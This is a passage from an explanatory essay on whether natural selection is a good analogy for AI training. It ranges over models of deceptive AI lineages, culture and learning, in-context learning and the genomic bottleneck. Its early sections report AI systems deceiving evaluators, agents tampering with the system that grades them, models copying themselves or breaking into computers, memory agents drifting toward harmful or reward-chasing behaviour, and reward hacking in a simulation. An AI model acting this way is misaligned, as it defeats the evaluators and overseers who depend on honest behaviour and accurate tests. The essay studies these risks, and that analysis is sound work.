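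When value and score were uncorrelated, about 35% of beliefs were deceptive by the end, up from an expected 25% at the start. When the correlation was perfect, none were. Stronger selection made the population settle sooner but had little effect on where it settled. In a harsher version, Eicher drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. Even when only 10% came from the deceptive cluster, deceptive beliefs made up 32% of the final population.

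That last result follows largely from the set-up. Eicher gave deceptive and benign beliefs the same average test score and neutral ones a much lower score, so the test mostly removed neutral beliefs. The simulation shows how quickly selection can spread deception that a test fails to detect, but not how often real tests fail. It also gives some support to Boudry and Friederich's confidence in attentive developers, because deception fell significantly, without a loss in test scores, when the evaluators improved, the tests adapted and mutation supplied new beliefs.

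The selection that Eicher describes partly exists, since developers build on models that test well and abandon others. But each laboratory has only a few lines of models, and its staff can investigate a suspicious result and retrain the model rather than automatically build on whichever one scored highest.

### Harris's theory of self-designing AIs

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris considers what would happen if AI systems designed their own successors. He models the possible programs as an endlessly branching tree, because a new AI may have little in common with its parent and a lineage never returns to an earlier design. The programs determine which successors they propose, while humans control fitness, which is the amount of computing power they allocate to each program's descendants.

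Fitness does not always rise in this model. For example, it falls if each program designs one successor that is less fit than itself. Harris therefore adds a condition he calls η-locking, under which every program has at least some fixed probability η of producing a locked copy of itself, which can then produce only identical copies. Locked copies preserve whatever fitness a lineage has reached. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges on the highest value that any lineage can reach.

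To study deception, Harris splits fitness into two parts that add together:

fitness = contribution from capability + contribution from deceiving evaluators

He assumes that programs pass on the two qualities independently. Total fitness is then highest only when both parts are, so the population becomes as capable and as deceptive as it can. Suppose capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 3. An honest program of the highest capability has a fitness of 10, and an equally capable deceiver has 13. If the two kinds start in equal numbers and only copy themselves, the deceivers' numbers grow 1.3 times as fast, and after 20 generations they outnumber the honest programs by about 190 to 1. This happens even if no program wants to survive or understands that it is deceiving anyone.

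The result depends on evaluators who never learn, and Harris leaves out any response by humans to the AIs' behaviour or by AIs to each other. If deception reduced capability, the most deceptive programs might not win. The result does not require a population, because gradient ascent on the same sum would also increase deception wherever more of it earned a higher score. The lack of rivals in ordinary training therefore does not protect against deception.

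Harris suggests selecting AI systems by objective tests instead of human judgement, which would remove the reward for fooling people. He accepts that systems might still exploit flaws in the tests, and an incident at OpenAI in 2026 suggests that this is a serious limitation. Lo and Zhao (2026) report in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that roughly 1,200 agents in one evaluation devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

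Parts of Harris's scenario already exist. He notes that AI systems play a growing role in designing their successors. In an experimental system called the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents rewrite their own code, test the variants and keep the successful changes. But people still set the direction of most of this work, and nobody has shown that a long line of AI systems, each designed by the last, has become more deceptive in the way Harris predicts.

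### When selection would favour helping people

Lo and Zhao ask in *Coevolution and Coexistence* when natural selection would make AI help humans. In their model, an AI instance can use resources either to serve people or to copy itself. They show that AI's dependence on people isn't enough to make it help them. If one lineage makes humans richer and humans then support all AI systems equally, selfish lineages share the benefit without having helped.

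Helping can spread if people direct their support to those who help. Instances of one model share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can disable them all. People may choose to restore the helpful ones first, so helping can insure a lineage against such failures. Suppose, for illustration, that in a normal year a self-directed instance leaves four copies and a helpful one leaves one. Every second year, all instances fail and people restore only the helpful ones. A wholly self-directed lineage dies out, and a wholly helpful one stays the same size. A lineage that stays two-thirds helpful doubles in a normal year and shrinks to two-thirds in a bad one, so it grows by a third every two years.

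The insurance loses its value if people can't tell which systems helped them or if AI systems learn to restore themselves. Lo and Zhao find that selection favours no help at all when accuracy in identifying helpful systems falls below one threshold or self-repair rises above another. This accuracy plays a role similar to relatedness in Hamilton's rule, because it determines how much of the benefit returns to those who helped. People may also stop checking, since checking takes effort and everyone benefits from the results, including those who don't check. If the checks are unreliable, harsh penalties can favour systems that only appear to comply.

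Optimists can thus point to a mechanism in the model by which selection could favour AI that benefits people, though it may not last. The model mostly describes a possible future. At present, people largely decide which systems to deploy, fund and restore, so selection among AI lineages mostly reflects human choices.

Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* examines agents that generate variants of themselves and keep the best. If the agents use the wrong measure of "best", searching through more variants takes them to the wrong behaviour faster. Natural selection acts on real outcomes and can correct the error, though perhaps slowly. In this case, blind selection is a safeguard against a problem that directed improvement creates, which is the reverse of what Boudry and Friederich's argument might suggest.

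### How close AI is to uncontrolled selection

Müller and colleagues distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts the distinction and puts current development methods in the breeder category, since people set the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage. They mainly disagree about how near uncontrolled evolution is.

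Müller and colleagues point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or broke into other computers to do so. They say this is "not yet a consequence of evolution" but could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Copying provides heredity, but selection also requires the copies to differ in ways that affect how many further copies they produce. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to measure how far a deployed system has acquired such properties, because without agreed thresholds nobody can tell when a breeder scenario has become an ecosystem.

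## Selecting a learning algorithm and editing a network directly

When a rat learns which part of a maze holds food, connections in its brain change but its genes do not. The knowledge disappears when the rat dies. Its young inherit a brain that can learn mazes, but each has to learn this maze for itself.

Two nested processes therefore shape an animal. Natural selection changes genomes over many generations, and within each lifetime, learning can change the brain in seconds. Selection can affect what a rat knows about the maze only indirectly, by favouring genes that build a better learner, for instance by altering how the brain is wired or what the animal finds rewarding.

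Gradient descent changes the weights of the same network that developers then use. CuriousApe11 (2023) suggests in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a question on the forum LessWrong, that natural selection is the wrong process to compare with gradient descent. Natural selection searched over the brain's layout, its starting state and its learning rule. In AI, engineers choose all three, with gradient descent as the learning rule. Its closest counterpart would be whatever rule brains use to adjust their connections.

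Shen (2025), in *Gradient Descent Emerges via Natural Selection*, simulated selection acting on a learning rule. A program evolved formulas that replaced the gradient in training neural networks. The formulas came to approximate the true gradient closely, and the networks learned their tasks. Selection can therefore find a rule like gradient descent, but the experiment does not show whether it did so in brains.

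### Byrnes's conditions for the evolution analogy

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, set out what would have to be true for evolution to be a good model of AI development. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly a human's breadth of ability.) He lists three conditions:

- People run an outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, that searches automatically for an inner algorithm.
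- The outer algorithm does most of the design work, so people don't know how the inner one operates. A search that only tunes a few settings of a human-written program doesn't count.
- The inner algorithm is the AGI, and it works with the outer one switched off. A person can answer a hard question without waiting for descendants to evolve.

Byrnes expected AGI to meet only two of these. He prefers another comparison, which he illustrates with a system that learns to play Pac-Man:

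| Human intelligence | Pac-Man system |
|---|---|
| Genome | The code for training and running the system |
| Within-lifetime learning | The training run |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained system |

Evolution has no row because the engineers who write the code have taken over its role.

One of his reasons is that people invented every well-known learning algorithm. Automated search suits programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. It suits learning algorithms poorly, because they take a lot of compute to run and rest on a few simple principles. The search would also be too slow if each candidate needed months to build up a common-sense understanding of the world. It would produce too few results to design anything, and the programmers would do better to inspect each failure and fix it themselves.

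Language models fit the evolution analogy better than this suggests. Gradient descent produces a network whose workings nobody fully understands, and the finished network answers questions with its weights fixed. Researchers still dispute whether that network can be a general intelligence by itself. Byrnes acknowledged that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had much of the necessary knowledge and could work some things out. He doubted that it could keep building new knowledge without further training, partly because its context window limits how much text it can take in at once. How well the analogy fits current AI therefore depends on how much a network can learn after its weights stop changing.

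### Pope's argument from wasted learning

Some writers cite human history as a warning about AI. Our ancestors' abilities grew slowly for millions of years and then, in an evolutionary instant, people were building cities and rockets. Nate Soares predicted in 2022 that AI might make a similar leap and that its good behaviour would not survive it. He called this the "sharp left turn". The researcher Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that the human leap had a specific cause that AI training lacks. His argument runs as follows:

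1. In most animals, whatever an individual learns is lost at death, so only genes carry information to the next generation.
2. Brains learn far faster than genomes change.
3. Human culture let each generation pass on part of what it had learned, so that learning began to accumulate.
4. The leap came from this accumulation, and needed no sudden improvement in the brain.
5. AI developers do not spend most of their computing power on learners that they then delete.
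6. Human evolution therefore gives no reason to expect a similar leap in AI.

Pope supports the claim about speed with a rough calculation. If a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation, while natural selection makes one. If people pass on only one part in 10,000 of what they learn, that is about 120,000 brain updates per generation, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes.

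This comparison treats one brain update as equal in value to one generation of selection. Pope thinks a brain update is probably worth more, but selection acts on many genes across a whole population at once, so a brain update could easily be worth less. The conclusion would hold even if a generation of selection were worth 1,000 brain updates, because culture would still be about 120 times as fast. It would fail if culture kept only about one part in a billion of what people learn.

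To support the claim about AI, Pope cites OpenAI's development of GPT-4. OpenAI tuned the training process partly on models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, then did one large run. Pope doubts that all the tuning used as much computation as that run. Developers do train many models from scratch, discarding earlier work, but each new model uses so much more computation than the last that reusing the old work would add little. Pope also cites an experimental method that trained an outer process to produce good inner learners and spent 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner learners than on the outer process. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner learning and got about the same performance.

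Pope does not rule out rapid progress, since AI systems might speed up AI research or gather new training data for themselves. He regards these as separate mechanisms that people can study in existing systems, and he expects them to produce a smaller jump than culture did for humans.

### A fresh training run in a new environment

Pope's argument about speed concerns how suddenly AI might improve. He makes a related claim in the same essay that is more relevant to AI traits, because in it he disputes the usual evidence that goals drift away from what a process selected for.

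That evidence is the contrast between early humans, whose desires mostly led to reproduction, and modern humans, who use contraception. Pope objects to the way people often describe this, as a system trained in one environment and then used in another, because nobody alive today was trained in the ancestral environment. A modern person's brain learns from birth and throughout life in a world of supermarkets and contraception. Early and modern humans are therefore two training runs of one design in two environments. We should expect them to behave differently, and the difference is little evidence about how a finished AI model with fixed weights will respond to unfamiliar inputs.

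The objection weakens the usual form of the inference, but human history still shows what can happen when a reward system remains after the conditions that shaped it have changed. Selection gave people a taste for sugar when sugar was scarce. Each person's lifetime of learning is like a new training run, and now that sweets are plentiful, the same taste contributes to poor health. AI developers could cause a similar problem if they designed a reward for one set of tasks and reused it to train a model on others.

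Byrnes develops this worry in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). He shares Pope's doubts about the analogy with evolution, so he replaces evolution with a fictional designer called Ev, who builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. She gives them a learning brain and some sensible drives, such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet food, checks that these work in the Africa of the time, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, people are playing video games, caring intensely about fashion and taking drugs to suppress the appetites she gave them. She could not have given them an explicit wish to spread their genes, because nobody in her test environment had the concept. The lack of that wish mattered little until people could remake their surroundings.

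Ev stands for AI programmers, and the story involves no natural selection, but it does require a learner that runs for a long time without supervision. Pope includes this lack of supervision among his conditions for repeating what happened to humans. A developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective left out human aims, give it about a billion times more optimisation than the outer process, and never intervene. Pope thinks no sane developer would do this. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) reconciles the two writers by attributing the danger to Ev's absence, whether or not generations of learners die along the way. On this reading, the inference about mismatched goals still holds for AI systems that learn unattended but is weak for those that people check and correct often.

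### What animals pass on without genes

In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, Jan Kulveit (2023) rejects the first step of Pope's argument. Animals pass on much besides genes. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers affect their offspring through conditions in the womb, and beavers leave dams to later generations. In monkeys, about 10% of the neurons in two areas of the cortex respond both when the animal makes a hand movement and when it watches another do so. Kulveit takes these "mirror neurons" as evidence that monkeys could already copy behaviour in great detail. If passing on learning was so valuable, and the means to do it already existed, it is odd that no other species advanced as rapidly as humans did.

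Pope replies in the comments on his essay that these channels already carry as much as they can. If a meerkat can teach its young only ten tricks, every generation starts with ten tricks beyond what its genes provide, but that number never grows. Human culture differs because the amount that people pass on keeps increasing.

Kulveit answers that animals may be limited by what they can learn, or by what is worth learning, rather than by their capacity to transmit it. A thought experiment from a commenter on Pope's essay supports Kulveit. If meerkats magically inherited everything their ancestors had learned, they would probably live much as they do now, only somewhat more successfully. On this view, human brains had to become able to use accumulated knowledge before accumulation could matter much, and this change may have been abrupt.

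Kulveit lists several other explanations for the human leap. Ideas may have become a second kind of replicator, spreading and evolving much faster than genes. Symbolic language may have made every existing channel more efficient. People may have bred themselves for cooperation by excluding aggressive individuals, much as breeders tamed dogs. He also imagines a world in which repeating a particular 128-bit string makes an ancestor 50% fitter. The ancestor could have been well able to copy the string for a million years, but changed only after discovering it. Such a leap doesn't depend on a store of wasted learning, so it could still happen in AI even if AI has no such store.

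This is a good reply to Pope's claim to know the mechanism, but, as Kulveit says, it does not make human evolution evidence that AI capabilities will leap. It also barely weakens the point about fresh training runs, which requires only that modern people acquire many of their goals during their own lives.

### How much is innate

Some psychologists would question even that. In a reply to CuriousApe11, Byrnes says he thinks evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm, while another school gives learning within a lifetime a smaller role. He names Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby as members of that school, and thinks Yudkowsky and Soares lean towards it.

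Byrnes's own position is close to the other extreme. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he argues, partly from the small size of the genome, that people are born with instincts but no web of concepts about the world. Everyone accepts that some behaviour needs little practice, since a foal can stand within hours of birth. The disagreement is about more specific mental content, and a reader of Pope's essay, for example, thinks the genome plausibly encodes a concept as abstract as "snake".

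Which comparison suits a given trait depends on whether selection shaped the trait fairly directly or people learn it during their lives. If selection built a specialised circuit for seeking rank, then whether AI will share human dominance depends on whether training contains anything like the rivalry that favoured the circuit. If children instead learn to dominate because it gets them toys and attention, the relevant process is within-lifetime learning, and a reinforcement learning system might also learn to dominate others if doing so earned it reward.

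Byrnes takes an intermediate position, in which drives are innate and goals are learned. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* he traces even people's most cherished values to innate social drives. He compares the genome to training code, which implies that developers would have to write such drives into the reward or produce them some other way. This removes one reason to expect kindness in AI. It also removes one reason to expect a survival drive, because a language model's training code contains no counterpart of pain. These conclusions do not rule out an AI copying such traits from human text or developing a survival drive through instrumental convergence.

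### Networks that learn with fixed weights

A trained network may itself be a learner, which would give AI systems two levels, as animals have, instead of the one described so far. Replying to CuriousApe11, Charlie Steiner suggested that evolution could be the better analogy for future systems that do a lot of meta-learning, or learning how to learn.

Language models already show a form of this, called in-context learning. If a prompt gives a few examples of a made-up code, a model can often decode the next message. The weights do not change, and the model loses whatever leaves the context window (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2026) argues that this counts as learning in the mathematical sense. However, models rely on their prior knowledge and the examples in the prompt, and do not explicitly encode what they observe.

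The line between reading examples and changing weights is less sharp than it looks. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that putting examples in the prompt has the same effect on part of a network as a small change to its weights. Suppose a unit has weights (2, 3) and, without examples, receives the inputs (1, 0). Its result is 2. Examples in the prompt change the inputs to (1, 1), and the result becomes 5. The unit would also have produced 5 from the original inputs if its weights had been (5, 3). If a is the input without examples, a′ the input with them and W the weights, the equivalent change is

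ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / |a|²

The equivalence is exact even when the prompt contains nonsense, so it shows that context can have the same effect as a weight change, but not that the change improves anything. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), how in-context learning works is still an open question. Researchers have constructed weights that make a network carry out gradient descent as it reads a prompt, but this does not establish that ordinary training finds such weights.

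Byrnes thinks this kind of learning has a firm limit. In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he imagines training a model on data with all traces of linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that the model could not build on them, because each concept depends on others and the network has a fixed number of layers in which to make sense of them all before it produces the next token. It then starts again with the same weights. A human student would also be confused on the first day, but studying would have changed her brain by the following week.

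A commenter replies that the model can write explanations to itself. The commenter argues that the model can use an explanation that took many steps to produce when it generates later tokens, and that the stored results of processing it can serve much the same purpose as updated weights. Reinforcement learning could also teach a model to write notes it can easily use. Byrnes responds that such notes are just more pages of textbook. Both accept that the models of the time were poor at this kind of learning, and Byrnes says nobody had run the experiment.

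Long reasoning can make training look more like evolution. A model may write many thousands of tokens before answering, and during reinforcement learning its weights change only after it has finished. One reader of Pope's essay asks whether this meets his conditions for repeating the human leap, since an inner process does a lot of work between steps of the outer one. The scale is still much smaller, because 100,000 tokens of reasoning is about 12,000 times fewer than the 1.2 billion brain updates in Pope's human generation. Another reader points out that training can adjust the weights in response to the reasoning itself, whereas selection can't act directly on an animal's thoughts. The same reader adds that the network keeps its weights for the next task, including whatever it has absorbed about human values.

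### Memory that outlasts the conversation

Like the rat's knowledge of the maze, what a model learns in context is eventually lost, in its case when the conversation closes. Developers have begun to work around this. *Teaching AI to learn* (2026), an article from the AI news site Transformer, explains that companies freeze a model's weights before release and store information about users in a separate database, which the model can consult like an attached file.

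Notes of this kind could work rather like culture, passing what one generation of models learned in use to the next without going through the weights. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a hypothetical model with a context window of a million tokens that needs half of them for any one task. If it completes ten tasks a day and saves 1,000 tokens of notes from each, it fills the other half in 50 days. By then its developer has released a better model, which inherits the notes and compresses them to make room for more.

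A commenter on Pope's essay gives a reason to doubt that this would set off the kind of leap he attributes to culture. Gradient descent uses far more computation than in-context learning, so even a perfect record of what models learned in context would add only a modest amount. That estimate was reasonable in 2023, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since then have come increasingly from extra computation when models are used. The record of that use is probably worth more now, though nothing suggests that it is worth 100,000 times as much as training.

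Other things matter besides the amount of information. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes argues that progress needs new ideas, a way of selecting the good ones, and a way of accumulating them. He thinks Pope focuses almost entirely on how ideas are transmitted. In early 2025, Byrnes judged that public models could accumulate knowledge only inside the context window or through more training. Agents can now also accumulate knowledge in stored memory, but they need to discard bad lessons, and experiments suggest they do this unreliably.

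*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how the problem arises in an agent that saves the interactions that earned good feedback and looks them up for similar tasks. Suppose a customer-service agent gets high ratings whenever it grants a refund. Its memory fills with refunds, and it starts to offer them to people who only wanted information, without any attacker or any change to its weights.

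*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports tests of such agents. As they accumulated experience, some became more willing to carry out harmful requests, and others began to pursue good feedback at the expense of what users needed. In one set of tests, none of the models behaved unsafely without memory. In a customer-service scenario, an agent's safety held steady until round 60, then collapsed. The researchers take this as a sign that a particular experience can trigger the change. *SEABench* (2026) proposes a benchmark for this problem that compares an agent before and after a series of updates to its memory, instructions or other parts.

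These agents have a working inner process that can change their behaviour in ways that training did not produce. This process resembles within-lifetime learning more than natural selection, since one agent adapts to its own feedback. So the results are some evidence for the mismatch that Ev discovered, where a learner's rewards lead it to behaviour its designer did not intend. They provide little evidence about dominance or a survival drive, because the feedback in these tests rewarded neither.

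A fuller second level would let the weights change during use. The main obstacle is that new learning tends to overwrite old, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Google's *Nested Learning* (2025) tries to avoid this by giving a network some weights that change quickly and others that change slowly. Transformer quotes Bing Liu, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on the subject, as saying that the method probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less". Google did not test whether the model could learn new skills in real-world settings, and it had at most 1.3 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards.

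Current systems have thus regained part of the second level. They learn quickly within a conversation and can keep notes afterwards, but most of their knowledge and habits still come from gradient descent acting directly on their weights. A person's upbringing is a closer comparison for those habits than the evolution of the species. If models begin to change their own weights in use, developers will also lose some of the supervision that Pope's optimism depends on. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, warns that pre-release safety tests may then stop being valid.

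## The genomic bottleneck

Natural selection can shape a brain only by changing genes, and the human genome holds far too little information to specify every connection in the brain. Anthony Zador's *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019) calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and argues that much of what animals do is innate. Spiders, for example, can hunt from birth. The genome must therefore hold these abilities in compressed form, as rules for wiring a growing brain.

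Gradient descent sets each weight directly, so a trained network's weights don't have to follow from a short set of rules. People have concluded from the bottleneck that evolution, unlike gradient descent, had to find simple, general solutions. Another conclusion people have drawn is that genes can influence human values only crudely.

### The size of the gap

DNA has four bases, so each base carries at most 2 bits of information. The human genome has about 3 billion of them, which makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with at least 1,000 synapses, or connections to other neurons. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits, so a list of where every synapse leads would take

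10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

or about 460 terabytes. That is roughly 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, and it leaves out the strength of each synapse.

Very small animals may have no bottleneck. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculate that a full table of its connections needs about 90,000 bits, and that its genome could hold about 2,000 such tables. Consistent with this, worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring.

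The genome has to encode a large brain's wiring as rules rather than as a table of every connection. For example, a rule that connects each neuron to its four nearest neighbours can specify a grid of any size. According to Zador, brains often seem to repeat modules, and the visual and auditory parts of the cortex have quite similar wiring.

The 405 billion weights of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B fill 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, more than a thousand times the size of the human genome. In Byrnes's view, however, the genome corresponds to the code that trains an AI system rather than to the weights. A million lines of code at 50 characters each would take up only 50 megabytes, less than the genome. The weights would then correspond to synapses, and a human brain has about 250 times as many synapses as the model has weights. The thousandfold difference therefore matters mainly for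 traits that selection encoded fairly directly in the genome, and much less for traits that people learn.

### A small network that builds a large one

Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested whether so little information could specify a working network. They used a large network to perform a task, such as recognising handwritten digits, and a small one to serve as its genome. Each neuron in the large network has a label made of 0s and 1s, loosely modelled on the molecules that growing nerve fibres use to recognise their targets. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces the whole large network.

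The researchers trained the large network briefly on its task, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. The small network's approximation became the large network's new starting point. They repeated this cycle 500 times.

For handwritten digits, the large network had 636,010 adjustable numbers and the small network that generated them had 1,973, a 322-fold compression. Before any training, the generated network recognised 94% of new digits, compared with about 98% after full training and 10% by guessing. With a small network of only 613 numbers, accuracy before training was still 79%. Shuffling the generated weights reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, so the small network had captured a specific pattern of connections.

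A network generated from a 92-fold compression classified colour photographs of objects such as cats and aeroplanes with 76% accuracy before training, compared with 89% for a fully trained network. It started ahead of a network with random weights, but then learned no faster than that network would have from the same accuracy.

Zador had suggested that a small genome might be an advantage, because it acts as a regulariser, a constraint that discourages needlessly complicated solutions. He illustrates the problem with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The natural next number is 10. But the formula

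2n + (4/3)(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)

fits the first four numbers equally well and gives 42 for the fifth. A straight line through the four numbers can only give 10.

If compression discards the accidental details of a task, a compressed network should adapt better to related tasks, but the evidence was mixed. A network generated for digits learned to classify pictures of clothing more slowly than one that started from random weights. The researchers suspected that the digit task was too simple to need general knowledge of images. The photograph network did better when they moved it to pictures of house numbers. Transferring all its layers through the small network worked as well as copying them, and took 92 times fewer numbers. Transferring only the first layer this way worked better than copying it, with the network reaching 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes through the training data instead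 of 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers, which are more specific to the original task, slowed learning.

The result most relevant to AI behaviour came from a reinforcement learning experiment that rewarded a simulated cheetah for moving forward quickly. Without compression, training often produced odd solutions, such as tumbling on its head or sliding along on its back. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what the designers intended. With 4.9-fold compression, the cheetah ran in a conventional way from the first attempt. When the researchers raised gravity by half, the compressed network did badly at first but soon recovered. The uncompressed network took much longer because it had to unlearn its odd ways of moving.

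This is the best experimental evidence that a bottleneck changes which solutions a system finds, though it comes from one simple simulation that compressed its network far less than the genome compresses the brain. For efficiency, Shuvaev and colleagues trained both networks by gradient descent, and the small network copied what the large one had learned, which genes cannot do. The result is therefore not evidence about natural selection as a search method. The cheetah's ordinary gait came from the narrow encoding, which developers could in principle add to gradient descent.

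### Later experiments

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi et al., 2026) applies the method to a network built from copies of one module. In one task, the network reads a stream of 0s and 1s and reports whether the last n digits contain an odd number of 1s, for every n from 2 up to some maximum. Each increase in the maximum adds another module. A small network generates only the links between modules.

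For a maximum of 40 and modules of 80 neurons, training the links directly requires adjusting 38 × 80² = 243,200 weights. The small network that generates the links needed orders of magnitude fewer parameters, and its size hardly changed as the task became harder. When modules had fewer than 60 neurons, the generated links also withstood random disturbance better than directly trained ones. The generated links were closely similar from one pair of modules to the next, whereas direct training produced unrelated sets of links. Both methods solved the task, so the task alone did not produce the simpler pattern.

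Hamidi and colleagues also used gradient descent for both methods. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* describes a 2022 experiment by Stöckl, Lang and Maass that was closer to evolution. They used evolution strategies, which make random changes, score the results and move towards the better ones. They searched only over the probabilities that different types of cell connect, and the resulting networks could control movement without learning. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes another variation on the method, in which the compressed code specifies a range of values for each weight instead of a fixed one.

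### Did the bottleneck make evolved solutions simpler?

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that natural selection favours simple solutions much more strongly than gradient descent does. Selection had to build each feature of the human brain with only a few genes. They suggest that a general disposition, such as one towards friendship or honesty, may need fewer genes than detailed rules for when each action is beneficial. Gradient descent can store huge numbers of separate patterns, so it has less need for general dispositions.

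The cheetah experiment gives this argument some support, but innate behaviour can also be very specific. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and Zador reports that young mice dig like their biological parents even when raised by mothers of the other species. *Natural noncoding pumilio variants retune value-coding interneurons to bias Drosophila oviposition decisions* links variants that affect the activity of one gene to differences in where strains of fruit fly prefer to lay their eggs. The variants appear to change how differently a pair of neurons responds to sugary and plain surfaces. A small change in DNA can therefore adjust a particular choice once the circuit behind it exists.

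The bottleneck limits the total information in the genome, which puts little pressure on any one trait. If a behaviour took 10,000 bits to specify, 750 megabytes would have room for 600,000 such behaviours. The real number would be much lower, since much of the genome is repetitive and genes must also build the rest of the body. Still, the genome could hold an intricate solution where it mattered enough. Showing that the bottleneck produced a particular general disposition would require showing that the more detailed alternative needed too much information.

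Genomes can also grow. The marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times the size of ours, so storage space alone cannot explain why the human genome doesn't hold more information. The rate at which selection adds information to the genome may be a tighter limit.

Gradient descent also tends to find simple solutions, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. The digit network had about ten weights for each of its 60,000 training images, enough to memorise the answers, but it learned a solution general enough to recognise about 98% of digits it had never seen. Engineers can also remove 90% of the weights from many trained networks with little loss of accuracy, so a network's solution is often simpler than its size suggests.

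A language model's weights are large compared with a genome but small compared with its training data. The weights of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra take up 1.1 terabytes at 16 bits each, while its 20 trillion training tokens amount to about 80 terabytes of text at a typical four characters per token. Text is repetitive, so the effective difference is smaller. Even so, the model cannot store everything word for word, and finding general patterns lowers its error.

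The two preferences may still differ in strength and favour different solutions. A rule that is short in DNA, such as "make another copy of this module", may have no short equivalent in a network's weights. The contrast Yudkowsky and Soares draw is plausible as a difference of degree, but nobody has measured how large it is for social traits.

The argument also applies to unwelcome traits. A general desire for status probably takes less genetic information to specify than rules for when status helps an animal reproduce. If the bottleneck helps explain why people value friends for their own sake, it may also help explain why some people want power for its own sake. Gradient descent would then be less likely to produce either trait.

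### Turner's inaccessibility argument

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, bases his conclusion on when genes exert their influence rather than on the genome's size. He starts with developers who want an AI to value trees. The AI will probably form a concept of a tree during training, but nobody knows beforehand which parts of the network will represent it, so developers can't pre-write a program that detects thoughts about trees and rewards them.

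Turner thinks the same obstacle limits genes. A child has to learn what death is, and the concept probably won't form at a predictable place in the brain. Genes therefore could not have specified a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear. He says the same of circuits for detecting thoughts about one's family, seeking power, cheating on a partner or another person's status.

Genes can specify circuits that respond to sensory input, because nerve cells from the eye occupy predictable positions. For example, genes could specify a crude detector for cute faces that connects to those cells and triggers a reward. Turner infers that human values arise from fairly simple innate circuits like this, combined with learning.

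Perhaps a concept such as "person" usually forms in the same position relative to simpler concepts, where an innate circuit could find it. Turner replies that people blind from birth develop a very different brain layout, so such a circuit would miss their concept of a person, yet they still care about others. He first put the chance that genes directly access several interesting mental events at under 4%, raised it to 8% after a discussion, and later lowered it to 3%.

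One commenter suggests that genes overcome the obstacle with a rough stand-in. A newly hatched chick has an innate circuit that responds to any large moving thing nearby, which is normally a parent. This signal trains a second circuit to recognise that particular parent. If a human is there instead, the chick will follow them. Childhood familiarity may also stand in for kinship, since people who grow up together seldom find each other attractive, while relatives who grow up apart sometimes do. Turner replies that the chick's learning starts from something it can see, so it does not show that genes can locate an abstract concept. Turner is right, but the example does show that a crude signal can produce a highly specific attachment in a normal environment.

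Jan Kulveit objects that Turner overlooks the body. Animals had systems for managing hunger, danger and reproduction long before they had complex brains. The newer parts of the brain sense the state of these systems and learn to predict it. When someone sees a dangerous-looking person with a weapon, the body's older fear response begins, so the learned concept of such a person becomes tied to fear without genes having to specify where the brain stores that concept. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this more, but asked for evidence that it gives genes access to abstract concepts.

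*The heritability of human values* criticises Turner using behaviour genetics, the study of how far genetic differences explain differences between people. But heritability doesn't show that genes encode values directly. Mathematical ability is also heritable, though genes presumably don't encode mathematical knowledge, and genes could affect values in the same way, by changing how a person learns. A commenter on that essay estimates that describing the brain's innate reward circuits would take perhaps thousands of lines of simplified code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions.

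Turner's broad claim that genes work mainly through simple signals holds up better against these objections than his stronger claim that genes have almost no access to concepts.

### When training can reach a concept

If Turner is right, neither evolution nor AI developers can locate a concept before learning begins. One commenter who shares his view finds this encouraging, because if simple innate rewards can guide a child towards caring about other people, developers may be able to guide an AI's values by similar means.

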